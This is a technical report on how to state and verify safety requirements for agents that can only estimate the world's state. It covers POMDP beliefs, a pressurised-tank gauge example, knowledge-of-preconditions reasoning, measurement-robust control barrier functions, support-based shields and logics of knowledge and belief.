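# Stating safety requirements over world states an agent can only estimate

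## States, observations and beliefs

A safety requirement is a condition that a system must meet to avoid causing harm. Most safety requirements are about the state of the world. For example, whether a robot obeys "Never open the valve while the tank is under pressure" depends on the actual pressure in the tank. But the robot has to act on the reading from a gauge, which is sometimes wrong. Anyone who writes requirements for an agent, meaning a robot or program that chooses actions, has to decide how to handle this gap between the actual state and the agent's estimate of it. There are several ways to do this, and they are not equivalent.

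In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot moving towards a wall that it must not hit. The wall has two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot gets a single altitude reading from a beacon that is always off by exactly one unit, and it never finds out whether the reading is too high or too low. A reading of 1.5 therefore means the robot is at either 0.5 or 2.5. It can still cross safely by remembering the reading, adjusting that number for each of its own later moves, and steering until the number is between 1 and 2. Both possible altitudes are then inside a door. So an agent can sometimes be safe without learning the fact its safety depends on, but the designer has to work out which situations look alike to the agent and what each action would do in all of them.

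Agents built on language models also can only estimate the state of the world. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for these agents because they store conclusions from noisy observations as settled facts, which loses the uncertainty.

### A model of acting without seeing

The true state is how the world actually is at a moment, whether or not the agent can observe it. An observation is what the agent's sensors deliver. It depends on the true state but may be noisy or incomplete. The standard mathematical model that joins the two is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. It consists of:

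- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- an observation model O(o | s′, a), the chance of observation o when action a has led to state s′;
- a reward for each action in each state, which matters less here, since a safety requirement limits what the agent may do in pursuit of reward.

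*Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) adds the probability of starting in each state, which the tank example below also needs. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

The model treats actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. Reading a gauge, for example, has its own effect on the state (usually none) and its own distribution of observations. The state can also include the condition of the sensor. In the example of the two doors, the hidden state includes both the robot's altitude and the beacon's error.

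A policy is a rule that uses the history of observations and actions, but not the true state, to pick an action, possibly at random. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications*, state this formally: if two histories contain the same observations and actions, the policy must treat them identically, even if the underlying states differ. Without this condition, the definition would allow policies that no agent could carry out. Gürtler and Kaminski (2025), in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, illustrate this with a game in which Anna tosses a fair coin out of sight and Bob guesses the result. Any strategy Bob can actually use wins half the time, but a program that could branch on the hidden coin would win every time. Similarly, in the tank example, the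 rule "open the valve exactly when there is no pressure" would always meet the requirement, but a robot that can only estimate the pressure cannot follow it.

How much worse a policy performs when it can use only observations depends on the problem. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial on software that computes such probabilities, includes a game in which the best observation-based policy does as well as one that has access to the state, and a variant in which it does worse.

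A run is one complete sequence of true states, observations and actions. Once the designer has fixed a policy, the model determines how probable each kind of run is, so "the probability that the robot opens a pressurised tank" has a definite value. Someone with the full record of a run could tell whether harm occurred, but the agent may not be able to, because it has only the observations and its own actions.

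### The belief and how it changes

The agent can do better than react to its latest observation. A belief is a probability distribution over possible true states, given everything the agent has done and observed. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief b gives to state s. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = [ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] / P(o | a, b)

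The sum on the right of the bracket gives the predicted probability of each state s′ after the action, before any new observation. The factor O(o | s′, a) weights that probability by how likely the agent's observation would be in s′. The divisor P(o | a, b) is the total probability of that observation, found by adding up the bracket over all states s′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

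A four-cell corridor from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates both steps. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different from the other cells, which look alike. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It tries to move east, which takes it east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, and it stays put if it cannot move further. From cell 2, it would probably have reached the goal, so if it does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for cell 1, 0.45 for cell 2 and 0.45 for cell 4. After another move east without seeing the goal, its belief for cell 4 rises to 0.736.

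A policy can also take the belief as its input instead of an ever-longer record of actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once an agent has computed its belief properly, more detail about its past actions or observations would add no information about the present state. This holds when the transition probabilities and the observation model are correct; if they are wrong, the belief is generally wrong too.

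The belief update is simple arithmetic when there are only a handful of states, but it usually has no exact solution for a robot with a continuous position, so engineers approximate it. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) consider a free-floating robot that can locate itself only by bumping into walls, and represent its belief as a set of sample positions. The samples move according to the robot's motion between measurements, and at each measurement the program redraws them in proportion to how well each one fits the new reading.

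Some authors use "belief" to mean only the set of states that remain possible, with no probabilities attached. Pan and colleagues do so because their environment is an opponent that may choose any permitted move, and its moves have no assigned probabilities. In this report, "belief" always means the distribution. The set is still worth keeping in mind because it includes every state with a nonzero probability, even one in a million, and excludes the rest.

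### The tank

A robot must decide whether to open the valve of a tank. Ten percent of the tanks it meets are under pressure. Before acting, the robot reads a gauge, which shows either "clear" or an alarm. The gauge reads "clear" for 5 percent of pressurised tanks, which is the dangerous error, and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of unpressurised ones. In the basic version, the robot reads the gauge once and then opens the valve or leaves it shut.

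As a POMDP this has two hidden states that matter, "under pressure" and "not under pressure". Reading the gauge does not alter the pressure, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the weighting remains. Among 1,000 tanks, the expected numbers are:

| | Gauge reads "clear" | Gauge gives an alarm | All tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Not under pressure | 810 | 90 | 900 |
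| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

The probability of a "clear" reading is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.815. After a "clear" reading, the probability of pressure is 0.005 / 0.815, or about 0.6 percent. The other 18.5 percent of runs produce an alarm, after which the probability of pressure is 0.095 / 0.185, or about 51 percent.

That second figure is no higher, even though the gauge catches 95 percent of pressurised tanks, because harmless tanks are nine times as common. The gauge gives a false alarm for a tenth of them, which is nearly as many tanks as all the dangerous ones. An alarm moves the robot from being fairly confident that the tank is harmless to thinking that either state is about equally likely, whereas "clear" cuts the probability of pressure to about a sixteenth of what it was.

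If the robot could read the gauge again, it would apply the same formula, starting from its latest belief. If the gauge's errors are independent, one alarm and one "clear", in either order, give a probability of pressure of about 5.5 percent, and two "clear" readings give about 0.03 percent. But if the gauge errs because its needle is stuck, the second reading repeats the first and adds no information. To represent that, the designer has to make the needle's condition part of the state, as Pan and colleagues do with the beacon's error.

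The tank example closely resembles the best-known toy POMDP, the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can listen before choosing, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, opening the door with the tiger carries a penalty of 100, and listening carries a penalty of 1. Over the long run, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, when it is about 97 percent sure where the tiger is. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the agent needs a lead of five, which makes it about 96 percent sure. In this problem, the penalties determine how sure the agent has to be before it acts. A requirement such as "never open the valve while the tank is under pressure" includes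 no penalties or odds, so the designer needs another basis for deciding how sure the agent has to be.

### Safety properties and guarantees

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of runs, which it calls executions and treats as infinite sequences of states. A system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A safety property, which makes the word "never" precise, stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen, an idea from Leslie Lamport's 1977 work. Formally, a property P is a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite stretch that has no continuation in P. For example, once the robot has opened a pressurised tank, nothing it does later can make the run satisfy the requirement that it never open one.

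Liveness, by contrast, requires that a "good thing" eventually happens, such as "the robot opens the valve at some point". No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen later. Every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A robot that never touches the valve satisfies the tank's safety property, so a designer who also wants tanks opened has to specify that separately.

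On this definition there is always an identifiable point at which the bad thing happens, but the agent may not be able to identify it. When the robot opens a pressurised tank after a false "clear", its own record up to that moment is the same as in a run where nothing is wrong. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) allows for this by attaching labels such as "valve open" or "under pressure" to the true states and writing the requirement as a logical formula over the labels ("the valve is never open while the tank is under pressure"). It does not assume that the agent can observe the labels, so the agent has to infer them.

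The standard for guaranteeing a safety property also varies. Pan and colleagues count a strategy as successful only if every run it permits is safe, whatever the environment does. Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish satisfying a requirement with probability 1 from satisfying it with at least some set probability below 1. They recommend the stricter standard partly because it is robust to errors in the transition probabilities. Whether a finite model meets it depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so a designer who enters 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8 still gets the right answer. The same error can change whether the model meets a threshold such as 99.5 percent.

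*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) accepts both kinds, a proof that the system always meets its specification or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not. Either way, the guarantee is relative to a world model, a description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The paper requires this model because without one we can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, and harm usually depends on outcomes. This reason applies directly to the tank. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) attaches the same condition to formal verification, which gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". For the tank, the assumptions are the figures of 10, 5 and 90 percent. If the gauge misses more than 5 percent of pressurised tanks, the calculated risk will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

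### What the requirement can be about

Authors who share all this machinery still attach the word "safety" to different things. Vahs and colleagues ask that the true state stay out of the unsafe set for the whole of a set period with at least a chosen probability, and *ConstrainedZero* (2024) likewise works with a set of failures and a bound on the chance that one occurs. Ahmadi and colleagues ask that the belief give the unsafe states no more than a fixed probability at each step. Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write a formula about the whole sequence of beliefs. For the tank, there are five candidates:

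- A true-state requirement is about the tank itself: the robot never opens the valve while the tank is under pressure, whatever the gauge reads.
- A requirement on knowledge lets the robot open the valve only if it knows that there is no pressure, which means that there is none in any possible situation that would look the same to the robot.
- A run-level limit caps the probability, fixed before the run starts, that the robot will open a pressurised tank at some point during it.
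- A belief limit lets the robot open the valve only if its belief at that moment gives pressure at most a set probability.
- An observation requirement is about the gauge alone: the robot opens the valve only after a "clear" reading.

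## Requirements on the true state and the knowledge they demand

The true-state requirement for the tank is only about the pressure, but to be certain of meeting it, a robot must never open the valve unless it knows that there is no pressure. The proof depends on an exact definition of knowledge.

### Knowing a fact

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) uses a definition of knowledge that computer scientists developed for networks of machines. The definition starts from all the runs that could occur, given how the agent and its surroundings work. A situation is one moment in one of those runs. The agent's local state is the information it can use at that moment to choose an action, such as its stored readings. Two situations are indistinguishable to the agent if its local state is the same in both. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that is indistinguishable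 from the present one.

An agent can know only what is true, because every situation is indistinguishable from itself. But a robot can believe with 99.97 percent confidence that a tank is not under pressure and still be wrong.

On this definition, an agent can know something without being able to reason about what it knows. Moses applies the definition to the switch of a bedside lamp. A switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is unlit, because no possible run has the switch off and the lamp lit. In the "on" position, it knows that the lamp is lit only if no possible run has a burnt-out bulb. The knowledge an engineer attributes to an agent therefore depends on which runs the engineer considers possible. An engineer who forgets about burnt-out bulbs will credit the switch with knowledge it does not have.

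A larger example from Moses shows how much an agent's knowledge depends on the set of runs. Four computers in a line each hold a number, and the first must print the largest of the four and nothing else. It holds 75, and the second computer reports 100. If every computer passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the first computer now knows that 100 is the maximum. If it cannot rule out a fifth machine further down the line, it would not know the maximum even after learning all four numbers. A computer can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose that messages take one tick of the clock, that no computer is more than three steps from the first, and that each forwards any number larger than those it has already sent. If nothing above 100 has arrived by the third tick, the first computer knows that 100 is the maximum. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*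 (2022) applies the same definition of knowledge to what computers learn from messages that do not arrive.

### The knowledge of preconditions principle

A fact is a necessary condition for an action if it holds whenever the agent takes the action. Moses's principle is that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, then so is the agent's knowing the fact.

Moses illustrates this with a cash machine. The bank requires the machine to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine cannot reach the bank's computers, so it refuses to pay her. The bank's rule is about Alice's account and does not mention what the machine knows. But if the machine paid customers without knowing their balances, in some possible run it would pay someone with an empty account.

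For the valve, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that in some situation the robot opens the valve without knowing that there is no pressure.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible situation that is indistinguishable to the robot and in which the tank is under pressure.
3. The robot's local state is the same in both situations, and its local state determines what it does, so it opens the valve in the second situation as well.
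4. There is therefore a possible run in which the robot opens a pressurised tank, which violates the requirement.

Step 3 contains the principle's main assumption, which is that the action is "conscious." Moses calls an action conscious if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent takes it. The term does not imply awareness. Any deterministic program that gets a turn at every time step satisfies the assumption.

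A robot that tosses a coin before opening the valve does not satisfy this condition, but the principle still applies. As long as the coin is independent of the pressure, it can also come up "open" in the indistinguishable situation, so harm is still possible.

If a robot cannot meet a true-state requirement, its designer may still be able to build a plant that does. Suppose the valve has a mechanical lock that pressure holds shut. The robot's command then opens the valve only if there is no pressure, even though the robot does not know whether there is any. The robot's local state no longer determines whether the valve opens, so the principle does not apply to the robot alone.

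### What the gauge would have to be like

Without such a lock, the robot can comply with the principle only by leaving every valve shut, including those of the 900 harmless tanks. Five of the 815 "clear" readings per 1,000 tanks come from pressurised tanks, and the robot cannot tell them from the rest, so it never knows that there is no pressure.

Further readings do not change this. After ten "clear" readings with independent errors, the probability of pressure is about three in a hundred trillion, but the gauge could still have been wrong all ten times.

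To meet a true-state requirement, the designer has to eliminate the gauge's dangerous error, which is reading "clear" for a pressurised tank. If the gauge never made that error, the robot would know from a "clear" reading that the tank was not pressurised, however many false alarms there were. With false alarms still at 10 percent, it could open 810 of the 900 harmless tanks and would never open a pressurised one. Reducing false alarms to zero while leaving the dangerous error at 5 percent would gain nothing. I doubt that any real gauge has a dangerous error rate of exactly zero, though. In practice, an engineer who relies on such knowledge is relying on a model that leaves out the remotest failures.

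### Safety margins for bounded errors

Many sensors have a known maximum error, which makes it possible for a robot to know that an action is safe. Suppose that opening a valve is safe below 2 bar and that the robot's gauge is never wrong by more than 0.3 bar. When the gauge reads less than 1.7 bar, every pressure compatible with the reading is safe, so the robot knows that it may open the valve.

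Control engineers have worked out the same idea for moving machines. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state, which is zero or positive in the safe states and negative in the unsafe ones. The controller must choose an input u that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h(x)),

where x is the true state and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and it never becomes negative. For a vehicle that must stop within 2 metres and whose speed u the controller sets directly, h(x) = 2 − x, and a simple choice of α gives the rule u ≤ k(2 − x) for some constant k. The vehicle slows down as it nears the limit.

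This rule needs the true position. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) replace it with a condition the controller can use, which requires a single input that satisfies the inequality in every state compatible with the measurement. This is the knowledge of preconditions principle stated in control terms. Because the condition is hard to check directly, they evaluate the inequality at the estimated state and subtract a margin of ε(a + b‖u‖), where ε is the largest possible estimation error, ‖u‖ is the size of the input, and a and b reflect how quickly the inequality's terms change with the state. For the vehicle, a = k and b = 0. If the estimate x̂ can be off by 0.4 metres, the rule becomes u ≤ k(1.6 − x̂), so the vehicle stops by an estimated 1.6 metres and its true position is at most 2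 metres.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested this on a Segway that located itself with a camera and drove at 1 metre per second towards a 2-metre limit. Without the margin, the estimated position stayed within the limit but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With a margin for errors of up to 0.4 metres, both positions stayed within the limit. The team chose 0.4 metres after comparing the camera's estimates with more accurate measurements, so the guarantee would not hold in conditions where the camera was less accurate than in those trials.

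Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that if the error bound is too large, adding a margin can leave no input that satisfies the stricter condition, even though the original one was achievable. They propose a controller that engineers can build without knowing the bound. It keeps the state in the original safe set when errors are small and in an enlarged set when they are larger. In effect, this relaxes the requirement, because the robot may cross the original boundary by a limited distance. That is acceptable only if there is free space beyond the boundary, and engineers still need an error bound to calculate the distance.

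Their simulations also show that caution can keep a robot from doing its task. The robot had to follow a winding route in a corridor, using estimates that always placed it further inside the safe set than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed with errors as small as 0.1. A strongly cautious version stayed safe at that error level, but the robot kept close to the middle of the corridor instead of following its route.

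### Unbounded noise

Engineers often model sensor noise with a normal distribution, which allows errors of any size. Every reading is then compatible with every state, so no margin is wide enough to guarantee that the true state meets the requirement. Engineers can get a bound by truncating the distribution at some large error, but *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) notes that guarding against the worst error within a bound can be more conservative than using the unbounded distribution.

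Random disturbances to a system's motion cause similar trouble, even with perfect sensors. A 2021 paper claimed that a type of barrier function keeps a randomly disturbed system safe for all time with probability 1, and several later works relied on this result. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the claim with the example of a particle that moves randomly along a line and counts as safe at zero or above. The particle satisfies the barrier condition at every positive position but can still move below zero.

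They also found that restoring certainty requires the ratio of the push away from the boundary to the variance of the noise to grow at least as fast as 1/(2h) as h approaches zero, but no real motor can supply an unlimited push. If the ratio grows only like 1/√h, and the noise does not fade near the boundary, the system still has a positive probability of reaching it.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) includes an example in which every input leaves at least a 30 percent chance of failure at each step. The chance of survival is then at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, over ten steps, and it tends to zero as the run gets longer. For this reason, that paper and *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed time. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and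 Egerstedt, 2026) does the same when the controller has only noisy information about the state.

### Computing whether certain safety is possible

For a finite model, a program can decide whether any policy keeps the true state safe with certainty. It does this by tracking the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, give the update rule. In the notation used for beliefs, if the support is B and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new support is

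B′ = { s′ : O(o | s′, a) > 0 and T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }.

The program collects every state the action could lead to and discards those that could not have produced the observation. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) calls the set of remaining states the agent's knowledge. The name fits Moses's definition, under which an agent that remembers all its observations and actions knows a fact about the present state exactly when the fact holds in every state in the support.

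A support is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. To find the supports from which the agent can guarantee safety, the program:

1. lists all supports that contain no unsafe state;
2. removes each support from which every action could lead, after some observation, to a support that is not on the list;
3. repeats the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

From any support that remains, the agent stays safe by always choosing an action that cannot take it off the list.

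Suppose a reservoir's level is low, middle or high, and its controller has no sensor. Every minute the controller must either fill the reservoir, which raises the level one step, or drain it, which lowers the level one step. Filling at the high level causes an overflow, and draining at the low level ruins the pump. Either one puts the system in a fourth state, "failed".

If the controller knows only that the level is low or high, it cannot guarantee safety, because each level has a safe action but no action is safe at both. If it knows only that the level is low or middle, it can fill, which makes the level middle or high, then drain, which returns it to low or middle. Repeating these two actions keeps the system safe forever, even if the controller never finds out the exact level.

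Now suppose that the pump sometimes sticks, so that an action may leave the level unchanged. The program removes every support:

| Possible levels | After filling | After draining | Removed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, middle, high | may fail | may fail | round 1 |
| low, high | may fail | may fail | round 1 |
| low, middle | low, middle, high | may fail | round 2 |
| middle, high | may fail | low, middle, high | round 2 |
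| low | low, middle | may fail | round 3 |
| middle | middle, high | low, middle | round 3 |
| high | may fail | middle, high | round 3 |

Even a controller that starts out knowing the exact level loses track of it, and eventually it has no action that is certain to be safe.

A float switch that reliably shows whether the level is high solves the problem. The controller drains when the level is high and fills otherwise. It still cannot distinguish low from middle, but it does not need to. If the switch could miss a high level even once in a million readings, all three levels would remain possible after a "not high" reading, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

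The method in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) needs only the graph of possible transitions and observations, because the sizes of the probabilities do not matter. The paper uses the set of winning supports as a "shield", which blocks any action that could leave the set while a learning agent explores. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also passes the current support to the agent as an estimate of the state. The guarantee does not hold if the designer leaves a possible transition out of the graph.

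Requiring safety in every possible run is also equivalent to requiring it with probability 1, as Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues note. This is because a violation happens after finitely many steps, and in a finite model every possible finite sequence of steps has a positive probability. For objectives about the indefinite future, an analysis of supports can give the wrong answer. Belly and colleagues give a small example with the objective of eventually never visiting a certain state again, where the analysis finds a winning strategy although none exists.

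The main obstacle is the number of supports. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 of them, which is 15 for the reservoir, about a million for 20 states and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Junges and colleagues solve the problem of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Their search method avoids listing the supports and handles models with billions of them. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues save work by storing only the largest winning sets, since a policy that is safe from a set of states is also safe from any part of it. In the robotics work described earlier, Chatterjee and colleagues made the running time exponential in the size of the largest support the agent can reach, instead of the total number of states. Informative sensors keep the supports small, which reduces computation in addition to making the robot safer.

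Another problem, which a faster computer would not solve, is that the support gives a one-in-a-billion possibility the same weight as a likely one. Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli (2012), in *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments*, describe a car that passes a pedestrian whose destination it does not know. They warn that allowing for everything the pedestrian might do can make the car too conservative, and that in many cases no policy will meet the specification.

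### The miners puzzle

The robot at the tank can always comply by leaving the valve shut. Under some requirements on the true state, no action is sure to comply. Suppose ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, A or B, and flood water is rising. A rescuer who does not know which shaft they are in can block A, which saves all ten if they are there and none if they are in B. Blocking B does the reverse. Blocking neither shaft saves nine miners wherever they are. The puzzle goes back to the philosopher Donald Regan. Frank Jackson posed a similar one, and Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane used the miners to develop a theory of "if" and "ought".

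Nearly everyone agrees that the rescuer should block neither shaft. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Blocking A saves more on average than blocking neither only if the probability that the miners are in A exceeds 90 percent. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) also concludes, using a formal logic of obligation, that the rescuer ought to block neither, given what the rescuer knows.

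Now suppose the requirement is to take whichever action saves the most lives, given where the miners actually are. The best action is then to block the shaft they are in. Blocking neither shaft is never the best action, and the rescuer knows this. By Moses's principle, the rescuer may block a shaft only if they know the miners are in it, and the rescuer does not know which shaft the miners are in. So no policy available to the rescuer is sure to meet the requirement, and the sensible choice, blocking neither shaft, is certain to violate it.

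Kolodny and MacFarlane's interpretation of "if" leads them to reject the following argument for blocking a shaft. If the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuer ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so the rescuer ought to block one of the shafts. *Indicative Conditionals and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2017) explains that "if p" in Kolodny and MacFarlane's theory directs us to a state of information in which p is known. "If the miners are in A, block A" is then advice for someone who knows that they are in A, and the rescuer doesn't know which shaft they are in.

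Reasoning by cases is sound when the same action is best in every case. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) discusses a rule of this kind: if you ought to do something given C, and also given not-C, you ought to do it without checking whether C is true. "Block the shaft with the miners in it" describes a different physical action depending on where the miners are, and the rescuer does not know which one to carry out, even though the instruction seems to fit the rule.

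Philosophers describe the conflict as one between what an agent objectively ought to do, which depends on the facts, and what it subjectively ought to do, which depends on its information. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) separates these two senses of "ought" using a puzzle by John Horty, in which an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain, while the coin is hidden. The agent knows that it objectively ought to gamble, since one of the bets is bound to win. This does not imply that the agent subjectively ought to gamble, because it cannot tell which bet will win.

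### Judging outcomes or guiding action

One conclusion from the puzzle is that a true-state requirement is a standard for judging what happened, not an instruction to the agent. An investigator with the full record of a run can apply that standard, but an instruction has to use information the agent has when it acts. On this view, "never open the valve while the tank is under pressure" defines the harm, and the designer still has to write the rule that the robot will follow.

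Moses's principle turns the requirement into an instruction to open the valve only when the agent knows that there is no pressure. The requirement also guides the designer, for whom Moses identifies two tasks. The first is to make sure that the necessary knowledge can reach the agent, and the second is to make sure that the agent detects when it has that knowledge. For the reservoir, the float switch accomplishes the first task, and the rule "fill only when the switch is off" accomplishes the second.

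This reply works well when sensor errors are bounded and some useful action is safe in all the possible states. With the tank's gauge, the instruction amounts to never opening a valve, which no operator would accept. For the miners, no instruction can be derived if the requirement is to do what is actually best. In both cases the designer has to decide how much risk of a bad outcome to tolerate, which a requirement on the true state alone does not specify.

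One of Moses's examples is a legal system in which only people guilty of a crime may go to jail for it. Under the principle, a judge would have to know that a defendant was guilty to jail them. Real courts convict on strong evidence that falls short of knowledge, so they sometimes jail innocent people. When new evidence clears a prisoner, an appeal court can overturn the conviction without finding that the trial judge did anything wrong.

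## Writing the requirement in a logic of knowledge and belief

The rule "open the valve only if you know that there is no pressure" is about what the robot knows, and a formula about the tank alone cannot express it. Logicians add operators for this purpose. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, defines the first two of these:

- G φ, "always φ", holds at a moment in a run if φ is true then and at every later moment.
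- K φ, "the agent knows φ", holds at a moment in a run if φ is true at the same moment of every possible run in which the agent would have received the same observations.
- B φ, "the agent believes φ", holds if φ is true in every situation that the agent considers possible.

K matches Moses's definition of knowledge for an agent that remembers all its observations and keeps track of the time. B has the same form, but the situations the agent considers possible may not include the actual one. B is also yes-or-no, unlike a belief distribution, so "outright belief" is a better name for it.

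Bollig proves that once an agent knows φ, it will always know that φ was true at some point. But the agent may not know that φ is still true. For example, if pressure can build up in a tank, a robot that knew the tank was safe a minute ago may not know that it is safe now.

### Three translations of "stay safe"

With → for "only if" and ¬ for "not", the true-state requirement for the tank is G(open → ¬pressure). A designer who wants to bring in the robot's knowledge can do so in at least three ways:

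| Rule | Formula | Openings permitted per 1,000 tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rule: never open when you know that there is pressure | G(K pressure → ¬open) | 1,000 |
| Go rule: open only when you know that there is no pressure | G(open → K ¬pressure) | 0 |
| Advance rule: know from the start that you will never open a pressurised tank | K G(open → ¬pressure) | 0 |

The stop rule permits every opening, even after ten alarms in a row, because an alarm never lets the robot know that a tank is under pressure. Of the 185 alarms per 1,000 tanks, 90 come from harmless tanks. The robot could also comply by never looking at the gauge.

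Each rule depends on a different kind of gauge error. If the designer eliminated false alarms, an alarm would prove that there was pressure, and the stop rule would forbid 95 of the 100 dangerous openings. The go rule would still permit nothing, because the gauge could still give a false "clear".

The advance rule is equivalent to the true-state requirement, although it looks like the most demanding of the three. Bollig sets as an exercise the proof that a system satisfies a formula φ if and only if it satisfies K φ. If every possible run is safe, then so is every run that looks to the agent like the present one, so the agent knows that its run is safe. Conversely, if the agent knows in every run that the run is safe, then every run is safe, because whatever an agent knows is true.

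By the knowledge of preconditions principle, a robot whose own state determines whether the valve opens must also follow the go rule. With a valve that pressure holds shut, a robot that sends the "open" command to every tank satisfies the advance rule but violates the go rule as applied to the command.

The advance rule is more useful as a condition for starting. The controller of the reservoir with no sensor could then begin if it knew the level was low or middle, but not if it knew only that the level was low or high.

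### What outright belief guarantees

A robot's program can apply the go rule only to what the robot believes about the world. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018) makes this explicit in a logic for aircraft pilots. In that logic, knowledge implies outright belief, and a pilot who believes something also believes that he knows it. A mistaken pilot therefore cannot tell his belief from knowledge, so the logic has a pilot act only if he believes the action is safe, whether or not it is.

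Replacing K with B makes the rule usable but weakens the guarantee. If the robot opens the valve whenever it believes that there is no pressure, the designer must also assume that such beliefs are true. Some authors use "know" for both knowledge and belief. In *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems*, Belle and Levesque (2018) define an operator called "Knows" but do not require its contents to be true, and they remark that "believes" may be the better reading.

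Engineers who verify robot programs often prove properties of the robot's beliefs, because they can check the program exhaustively but not its surroundings. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) considers a robot that lifts rubble off a trapped person. It proves that if the robot believes the person is at a certain position, the robot will eventually form the intention to free them. The paper could not prove that the robot would ever believe the person was free, because that depended on its sensors. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives a similar example of a checkable property, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal.

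The choice of operator can change a requirement considerably. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety system for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot was required to keep a safe distance from obstacles. They implemented this as a rule that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, and verified the part of the software that makes this decision with a program that explores every possible behaviour. The rule is the stop rule with B in place of K, and like the stop rule it lets the robot keep moving when its sensors report nothing. If the laser scanner misses an obstacle, the robot can therefore hit it without breaking the rule. Benjumea and colleagues state that their framework does not verify low-level sensor processing.

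### A plane flown on belief

To prove something about the plane or the tank itself, a logic has to include the physical world as well as the agent's beliefs. Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed one that does ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). They started from differential dynamic logic, whose programs combine a controller's decisions with differential equations for motion. In this logic, [α] φ means that φ is true after every possible execution of the program α. Engineers prove a controller safe by proving a formula of the form

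pre → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

This means that if the starting condition "pre" holds, the system is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and then the physics runs. Such a controller normally has access to the true state. Martins and colleagues add an observation step, which gives

pre → [(obs; ctrl; plant)*] safe,

and the controller's decisions depend on what it believes after observing.

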